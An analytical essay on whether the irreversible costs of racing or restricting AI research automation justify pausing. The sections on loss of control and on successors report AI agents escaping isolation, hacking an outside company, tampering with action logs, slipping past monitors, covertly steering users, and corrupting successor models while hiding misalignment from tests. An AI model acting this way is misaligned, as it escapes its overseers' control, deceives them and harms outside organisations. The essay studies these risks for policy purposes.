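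Suppose instead that the government could undo a bad launch at a cost of 50 and so avoid the loss of 300. Launching would then be worth 20 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 90, and the government should launch. The two choices are equal when undoing costs 100. Above that, holding is better, even though the launch could still be undone.

Now suppose that undoing the launch is free but takes half of the second period. If the harm builds up evenly, the government loses 150 in the bad case and launching is worth 70, so holding is slightly better. If the whole loss occurs on the first day, being able to undo the launch is worth nothing, and launching is worth 40 again. A shutdown procedure that takes a month may therefore be adequate against a harm that grows over years but useless against a sudden one.

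The same arithmetic applies to restrictions. Holding was worth 80 only because the government could lift the hold for free once it had good news. If lifting it cost 60, holding would be worth 0.8 × (100 − 60) = 32, and launching immediately would be better, even though nobody could undo it. Rinehart and the advocates of caution disagree largely about how large these two costs are.

### Losses that money cannot replace

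Sunstein separates two things people mean when they call a harm irreversible. One is the loss of options, which makes it worth spending more to stay flexible while information is missing. The other is the loss of something that has no real substitute. People who mourn an extinct species mean that no sum of money, and no other species, would be the same thing, not just that replacing it would be expensive.

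A loss without a substitute need not be infinitely bad. People pay to protect an endangered animal, for example, but only up to a point. Unlike option value, the idea of a loss without a substitute gives no formula for how much extra caution to take. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that a loss may be irreparable even when remedies exist, if they are inadequate.

A permanent loss of human control over AI would belong in both categories. It would remove nearly every later choice, and no payment could make up for it. Other investors can replace a company's lost investment, though perhaps too late. But delay can also cause losses that nothing can replace, even if a later government can easily repeal the restriction. Matthew Barnett, who is sceptical of slowing AI down, points out that people will die of old age while waiting for AI that might have extended their lives.

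A loss can also be permanent without being important. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which people don't take special precautions to keep.

### Barnett's objection and a test

Barnett has also attacked the option-value argument. In February 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user emre kaplan argued that AI would probably change the world irreversibly, so people should take time to learn before training the most powerful systems. He wrote that raising the chance of a utopia instead of a mediocre future by 2 percent seemed far more important than reaching utopia ten years sooner. Barnett replied that all actions are in some sense irreversible, and that large changes merely tend to be less reversible than small ones. On that reading, the argument becomes a general rule to delay large changes, which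 would have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress.

The first part of this is true but matters little for timing. Sunstein makes the same observation about a man who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. But the man can still work or play tomorrow, so he has about as many choices as before.

The industrial revolution is a harder case because it did remove later choices. Addressing it requires criteria beyond size and permanence. Sunstein quotes the economist Anthony Fisher, who says the reversible alternative has option value only if the future is uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a related warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a series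 of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss, and a meaningful decision to make at that point.

These conditions suggest a test. Anyone who wants to postpone a step because it is irreversible should be able to name:

- the later choice that the step would remove
- the information that would make someone want that choice
- the date by which that information should arrive.

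If nobody can say what information waiting would bring, or when, then waiting has no quasi-option value, however large the change. The step may still be a bad idea, but the argument against it must then rest on today's expected values.

If a government in 1780 had considered holding back the steam engine, one later option at stake would have been keeping the carbon dioxide in the air at its old level. To see the value of that option, the government would have needed to know that carbon dioxide traps heat, which scientists did not show until the 1850s. With a ten-year delay, it would have lost ten years of growth and learned nothing about the climate. Another user in the thread, Michael_PJ, similarly doubted that people could have used whatever they learned during a delay, but thought delaying might have been right if they could have. He added that a good result does not show that caution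 would have been wrong beforehand.

The date when information is expected to arrive has to be realistic for a world in which the step is on hold. If the information comes only from using a technology, restricting that technology delays it. According to an AEI essay, early rules put a man with a flag in charge of locomotives on the road, and road users never learned how fast the machines could go, so many more people came to harm after the rules ended.

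### Three cases

#### A statute with no expiry date

Suppose a legislature limits AI research automation and sets no end date. It can still legally repeal the law, but it may no longer be able to do so quickly or cheaply, because companies will have spent money on compliance and officials will have built an agency to enforce the limit. Sunstein cites an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about a psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built. Judging how strong this tendency is for technology restrictions requires looking at how long past ones lasted.

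The legislature would want to lift the limit if it learned that automation was speeding up progress less than people feared, or that developers could control the resulting systems. The regular figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could provide some of this evidence fairly soon. The statute therefore meets the test for a step that is hard to undo, and Rinehart's argument has some force against it. That argument would be much weaker if the statute expired shortly after the evidence should arrive.

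An expiry date is also risky, because legislators might fail to agree on a renewal when the restriction is most needed. Sunstein calls the benefit of deliberately giving up flexibility "precommitment value", and his example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. A government that expects companies to lobby successfully for an early end to the restriction might want a law that is hard to repeal.

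#### The public release of model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an act that nobody can undo. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Once a company publishes them, it can no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy. Outside testing and some months of supervised use before publication could reveal that the model helps people carry out serious attacks, or that it can do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor.

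The company can get that information without publishing the weights by first running the model on its own servers, where it can still shut off access. It can release the weights later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes the same approach for companies adopting AI, which can learn from a limited pilot while keeping the larger decision open. How many options publishing removes also depends on what the model can do. If equally capable weights are already public, publishing another set removes almost none, so the fact that it can't be undone is little reason to delay.

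#### A three-month pause

A three-month pause delays a developer by three months, but the delay alone doesn't remove a later choice. That happens only if the developer can't resume where it stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that the developer can, and that after a pause it follows exactly the path it would otherwise have taken. The assumption would be false if key researchers left or if customers moved permanently to a rival.

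In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. A three-month pause would use a quarter of that time. But this result largely follows from the model's assumptions of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, and a country with a closer rival would have less time to pause.

A pause could also last longer than planned. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett says an indefinite pause could start as one that governments intend to be temporary. Setting a fixed date on which the pause ends without a vote would make this less likely.

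During a three-month pause, a government could commission an assessment similar to METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks, and have the result before the pause ended. Without such work, the pause could do harm. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a month of pause adds a month of exposure to existing systems, and if safety research makes no progress during that month, the added exposure is the only effect.

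## What unchecked acceleration could make permanent

Clearing a forest removes later choices, but it is less obvious that speeding up AI research does. Some of the possible losses would be impossible to undo. People could undo others, but only with great difficulty or too late to matter. How soon it would be too late depends on how fast AI is improving.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

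In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that acceleration might outrun any response. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

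In their model, A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. Quality improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

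Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

By then a doubling takes about two weeks. A government that needed three months to respond would see less than one doubling in that time if it began on the first day, but nearly four if it began in month 14. On these numbers, the option of restricting AI research automation remains useful for about a year after full automation. After that, a government could still use it, but would respond too slowly for it to be worth much.

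These estimates are weak, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend below 1. If r were 0.73, the bottom of one interval, and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about a fifth longer than the last, giving the government more time at each step. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger machines. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which may bias them in the other direction.

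Speed would also matter outside AI companies. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In hacking, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they might keep pace with each other.

### The argument from bottlenecks

AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, an explosion from software alone looks impossible, according to a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu that Chan and colleagues cite. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for training and experiments in the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from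 very small models, while other small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale.

Training data could also run short. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Models can instead learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. That suits much of AI research, but in fields like biology the feedback is slower and more expensive.

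Amdahl's law implies that the steps that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the others. Training runs are probably the slowest step, as they can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If every round needs a three-month training run, a company gets four rounds a year, and a regulator has a chance to intervene between them. Companies can shorten a round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though it is unclear how much time this can save. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so ruling out infinite growth doesn't guarantee that a government will have time to respond.

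Nobody has yet measured a self-sustaining loop, in which progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. METR measured a near-doubling of pace at Anthropic, but this doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing. According to CNA, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison.

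METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones. It isn't confident in that result, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

At twice the earlier pace, a law that takes a year to pass arrives after what used to be two years' worth of progress. That still leaves time to act, but it would be unwise to assume this will last, since specialists have already underestimated the pace once. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The bottleneck argument is good evidence that a government could still interrupt the process today, but much weaker evidence that it could do so after full automation.

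### Loss of control and the agent incidents of 2026

People could lose control of AI systems even without an intelligence explosion. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that the danger could begin with present systems, as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision.

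The process would start with a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Tests would miss the problem, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The company would then give the agent an employee's access, which the agent would use to act outside its instructions. In the worst case, it would end up running on computers the company does not control.

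There is direct evidence that tests have failed. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently could not distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. The idea that an agent could survive for long outside its developer's computers is much more speculative. Chan and colleagues suggest that more capable systems might form persistent networks that are difficult to contain.

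That would probably be the point of no return. A developer can switch off an agent that depends on the developer's machines, but if copies are running elsewhere and can move, someone has to find them all. Pistillo and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded" if it could do great damage but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. They think the first real-world series of bounded incidents happened in 2026 and involved all the leading AI companies.

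The largest incident happened in July. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents found a way to communicate, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

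In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite controls meant to prevent it. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies paused some of their work after the summer's incidents.

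People regained control each time, so these incidents are evidence that loss of control is currently reversible. But the known delays before anyone stopped or identified the agents ranged from hours to about a week, and in the largest case the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew that its agents were responsible. Such delays are tolerable while agents depend on their developers' computers, but they might be long enough for the loss to become permanent if an agent could copy itself elsewhere.

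A bigger incident would also take longer to review. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, reviewing them all would take almost two years, though staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now believes there is a real risk that people will soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and permanently. This is one expert's judgement, but it is notable because he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Chan and colleagues mention some reasons for doubt. AI might far exceed people in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. It could also speed up safety research.

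### Successors that nobody has checked

An agent that does AI research can influence the model that replaces it. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent distorts its successor's training so that the successor has similar goals. Agents also help run the tests and could hide the misalignment. The company then puts the successor to work on research, where it has the same opportunity to influence the next model and is more capable of doing so.

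Agents already generate training data, build test environments and summarise evaluation results, and people see very little of this work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50. From the flagging rate, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review roughly 0.0001% of agent activity or less. The monitors are themselves AI systems and may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

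Still, nobody has shown that a full cycle has happened. Pistillo and colleagues cite cases of agents attacking outside websites and companies, but none of an agent corrupting its successor. People at AI companies still decide whether to train and deploy a new model.

A company that discovered such a flaw could return to an older model and start again, so at first the damage would be slow to undo but not permanent. If each generation takes three months to train and the flaw entered three generations ago, the company loses nine months, which it may be unwilling to accept if it has close rivals. This won't work if the company can't tell which generation introduced the flaw because agents it no longer trusts wrote the tests and kept the records. To recover, it needs at least one earlier model, along with tests and training data, that people have checked for themselves.

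### Dependence on systems people no longer understand

As AI gets faster, companies have more to gain from removing people from the process. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 10 hours of human review. Removing the review saves a tenth of the time. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, 10 of them review. Removing the review would then save more than half the time. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

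People who no longer do the work may lose the expertise they need to check it, and may accept whatever they are given. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time participants chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. The volume of AI output also makes independent checking harder. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents generated.

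Software can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to read it all to trust the result. But there is no equivalent check on whether a company has chosen the right research direction or whether a safety assessment has left something out. Pistillo and colleagues therefore consider handing over decisions more dangerous than handing over coding.

This handover is far from complete. People still set the main research directions, and METR's interviews at Anthropic indicated that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, Infobae reports.

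Dependence is probably the easiest of these losses to reverse. People can relearn skills, and a company could pay a team to keep practising them. But relearning takes time, and switching off the systems in the meantime would stop the research and anything else that relies on them. Intervention would come too late if a serious fault needed fixing before people could learn how the system worked.

### Models and methods that spread

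Neither stolen nor published model weights can be recalled, and theft also takes the decision away from the company. Faster research makes both theft and publication more serious, because the models being copied are more capable.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a leaked model may be dangerous even if it has no directly harmful use. If the model can help with AI research, more groups can work at the frontier, and a later pause needs the cooperation of all of them. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of malicious software that sustains itself with open-weight models. A developer could not stop this software by shutting down its own servers.

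The spread of research methods can also be permanent, because a company that deletes its own model can't erase what its rivals have learned about building one. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

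Automating research with a stolen model would also require chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming that expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's. A thief with the same model and a thousandth of the chips would have a thousandth of that workforce. A government can therefore limit the damage after a leak by controlling chips, though such controls become less effective as algorithms improve.

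### Power in one company or state

Keeping models secret reduces the risk that they spread but may concentrate power. A company could use its best systems internally while the public has much weaker ones, and a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. A lead matters more when progress is faster. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

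At first, a legislature could still break up a company that had become too powerful, or voters could remove a government, though either might be difficult. Chan and colleagues worry that automating key state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If officials and soldiers could no longer block an order by refusing to carry it out, taking power back might be impossible.

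IFP calls the risks of concentrated power speculative but notes that companies have often used power imbalances to cause widespread harm. One reason to doubt these risks is that AI capabilities have so far spread quickly. A May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson, which Chan and colleagues cite, puts open models only four months behind the best closed ones. But companies' unreleased models are more capable than anything the public can use, so the real gap is probably larger. The spread of models makes a later pause harder, but it also helps keep any one company or state from becoming dominant.

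A restriction would not necessarily prevent such concentration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as high if the US government races to control AI alone, and as medium under either a worldwide halt or light regulation. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly designed restriction to slow research at every company except one it favoured.

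## What restriction could permanently cost

People who oppose restrictions on AI research automation also appeal to irreversible losses. Some of these would only be delays, as when developers resume where they stopped after a short pause. A loss is permanent only if the country is on a worse path after the restriction ends and can't leave it by spending more or working harder. A country could permanently lose its lead over its rivals, its researchers, or investment. It could also lose the ability to lift the restriction.

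### The American lead over China

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI capabilities, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique known as distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies stopped improving, Chinese companies would eventually have nothing new to copy.

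If China closed the gap evenly over 12 months, the United States would lose a quarter of its lead (one to two months) during a three-month pause and half during a six-month pause. In practice, China would probably gain faster at first, while there was still American work to copy, and then slow down.

Other estimates of the lead are similar. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, or more than a few months ahead of each other. Edwards and Emberson's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months is at the low end, but companies' unreleased models are further ahead. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially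 if the worry is that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it.

That distinction matters for whether the United States could regain a lost lead. A Chinese company that caught up would have to find the next improvements itself, and American companies could then copy them. The United States would also still have the advantages that gave it the lead, such as more chips, unless the restriction had driven them away.

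A developer could probably regain a lead lost before full automation, but may not be able to regain one lost during rapid self-improvement. With the average values in Chan and colleagues' model, a developer two months behind is less than half a doubling behind when doublings take 4.5 months, but about four doublings behind when they take two weeks.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that going at full speed would protect the lead, because American companies can't yet stop a foreign state from stealing their models. If the United States kept a six-month lead by going at full speed and China then stole its best model, most of the lead would disappear at once. A three-month pause that shortened the lead by a month and a half but prevented the theft would leave the United States four and a half months ahead.

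This works only if companies use the pause to improve their security. It also relies on the United States being able to speed up again if China gets close, which would be impossible if the restriction were hard to lift. The group accepts that, theft aside, pausing early would seem to use up time that the country might want for a later pause.

### Researchers who leave

The best-known case of a restriction threatening to drive scientists out of a country is the American limit on stem-cell funding. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed, though scientists could still use private or state money. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England that year, and many people expected others to follow.

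*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) found that American output in stem-cell research fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners then led a recovery. California's voters approved $3 billion for the research in 2004, and President Barack Obama lifted the federal limit in 2009.

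For the field as a whole, the loss was mostly a delay, although researchers at less prominent universities may have lost more. But a setback of about two years would matter far more in AI, because it is at least three times as long as the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead.

In other respects AI researchers have less reason to leave. They need large amounts of computing power as well as a job, and few countries can offer both. A restriction on automation also doesn't stop people from doing research. If a company could use only models at least nine months old to automate research, it would probably need more human researchers, at least at first. A full pause is harsher because it stops the people who train frontier models from doing that work.

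Anthropic dealt with this problem during its pause in the summer of 2026 by reassigning staff. About 150 product engineers moved to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers helped with safeguards and security. The company thus kept their skills, and each reassigned team could return to its old work once it met security criteria.

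Restraint might even attract researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, though he has an interest in saying so. Still, over 1,300 people signed the industry letter asking for the ability to slow down, so they are unlikely to emigrate if a government provides it.

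### Chips, data centres and the investors who pay for them

Chips lose value with age, whether or not anyone uses them. In 2025 the largest cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, while some critics thought three years was more realistic. If a chip sat idle for three months, its owner would permanently lose 5% of its price on a five-year schedule, or a little over 8% on a three-year one.

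However, few proposals would leave chips idle. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest pause, companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. They would keep earning revenue, though prices would probably fall if so much capacity came onto the market at once. Data-centre buildings and power connections last for decades, so a short restriction would barely reduce their value.

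Whether investors keep buying new chips matters more than what happens to the old ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows why with a model in which computing power doubles every six months. An unrestricted developer spends half of its computing power on capability research. A developer that starts a year late has four times as much computing power as the unrestricted developer had at the same stage, so it can do the same research with an eighth of its total. It reaches every milestone exactly 12 months behind the original schedule.

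In the model, a year is also the longest the country can delay before a rival catches up. The late developer can use any computing power it doesn't need for capability research to do safety research instead. If it uses all of that spare computing power this way, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all the value from the first two years. A plan that begins with 7.5 months of safety research reduces the loss to 4.1%, but it works only if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply.

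This depends on new chips arriving throughout the delay. If investors bought none for a year, the late developer would begin with no more computing power than it had before the delay. It would still need the usual half for capability research and would have nothing extra for safety.

Investors might stop buying because they don't know how long a restriction will last. This is Bernanke's bad news principle again. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth 130 if the legislature lifts a restriction at its next vote, or 85 if it renews the restriction. If the two outcomes are equally likely, building now has an expected profit of 7.5. Waiting for the vote and building only after good news has an expected profit of 15, minus the cost of the delay. A permanent restriction that made the data centre worth 105 for certain would lower its expected value from 107.5, but the investor would build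 at once.

Investors could also build data centres in another country. They would not move a finished data centre back when the restriction ended, although they might build the next one at home. A restriction that lasted through several rounds of construction could therefore change where the industry is located for decades.

### Laws that outlast their reasons

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that regulations are harder to change than people expect. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The act is still law but does little harm, since it covers devices that hardly anyone uses. An outdated limit on AI research automation could do much more harm because companies would still want to do what it forbade.

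Past restrictions on technology vary greatly in how long they lasted:

| Restriction | Length | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists postponed some experiments that combined genes from different organisms | A conference replaced it with safety rules, which the US government later relaxed |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | The government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Case-by-case review replaced it, but a 2025 presidential order suspended some funding again |
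| US ban on overland supersonic flight | From 1973 | Civil aircraft could not fly faster than sound over land | President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025 |
| US nuclear power regulation | Since the 1950s, and much stricter from the 1970s | Reactors took longer to build and cost more | Still in force, though Congress told the regulator in 2024 to license reactors more efficiently |

The recombinant DNA moratorium appears to have done little lasting damage. Scientists proposed it themselves and met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow it. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976 and helped produce human insulin in bacteria two years later. But the moratorium was voluntary and covered only certain experiments, and the people observing it wanted to resume their work and had the authority to do so.

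The supersonic ban lasted much longer, partly because it limited speed, when the government was concerned about the noise of sonic booms. Even a supersonic aircraft too quiet to bother anyone on the ground would have broken the rule. A fixed limit on computing power could become outdated in the same way if companies learned to build more capable models safely.

Even so, the ban may not be the main reason supersonic travel disappeared. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before the ban. Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic but was very expensive to operate, and it retired in 2003.

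Nuclear power is the closest of the four to a permanent loss. American regulators authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. The next reactors they authorised, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget, partly because suppliers and builders had lost experience that money alone could not quickly replace.

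It is unclear how much of this was due to regulation. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, interest rates had risen, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had frightened the public. Winter and Bullock say only that overregulation "arguably" had disastrous economic and environmental consequences.

A government can't use four famous cases to estimate how likely a new restriction is to last. People remember the recombinant DNA moratorium because it ended well, and the supersonic ban because it lasted so long. Restrictions that lapsed unnoticed rarely appear on such lists, and if a restriction stopped a technology altogether, nobody knows what the technology would have become. A ban may also last because few people want what it forbids. AI companies and their customers would push much harder to end a restriction than airlines did to allow supersonic flight over land.

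People were already working on rules to replace the two short restrictions while they were in force, which may be why they ended. But these restrictions were also narrower than the other two, since one was voluntary and the other applied only to federal money, and four cases are too few to separate these explanations. In all four cases, the country had no rival a few months behind in a technology that could speed up its own development.

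### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies' own pauses are more direct evidence, although they were short and the companies chose when to end them. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

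Some work stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that it would hold its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it did smaller-scale training and tested its safeguards. Many research jobs involving hacking or the Astra model also had to meet tougher security requirements before they could resume, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

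Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's summer pause affected the training of unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Its product teams also stopped developing new features. The pause set back Anthropic's work, but apparently only temporarily, since the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models in November.

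In its next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October.

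During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed. METR and the research group Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

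The training environments did not get their live internet connection back. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research job's model from producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the run continued for more than two hours after a person began reviewing the alert. The new system would have shortened that time only if someone had ordered a halt sooner.

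No incident prompted the latest pause. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

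Outsiders can't check how long this delay is. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. But the post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus on 26 October, and false statements there carry legal risk.

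The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares in November, the largest initial public offering on record. The share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay. Tech Trenches explains that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But they did not abandon the company over a delay of several weeks. They might react differently to a government restriction with no clear end.

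The effect on Anthropic's lead is harder to judge. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are only a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei's figure is the delay to one training run, while Lifland's is how much later a level of capability will arrive when the rest of the research continues. If Lifland is right, Anthropic loses almost none of its lead, but the delay also gains very little time before dangerous systems exist. The main benefit would then be that Anthropic improves its security before it has a more capable model to protect.

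A restriction on using new models for research could have a much larger effect. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. If China kept its present pace, the 3.5-to-5-month delay could eliminate the American lead, on the AI Futures Project's lower estimate of that lead. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies also slowed down because they lacked better American models to copy.

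Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For example, it held back the Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But Anthropic was delaying the release of a finished model, and the losses from stopping the research behind the next one could be quite different.

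## Weighing two irreversible losses against each other

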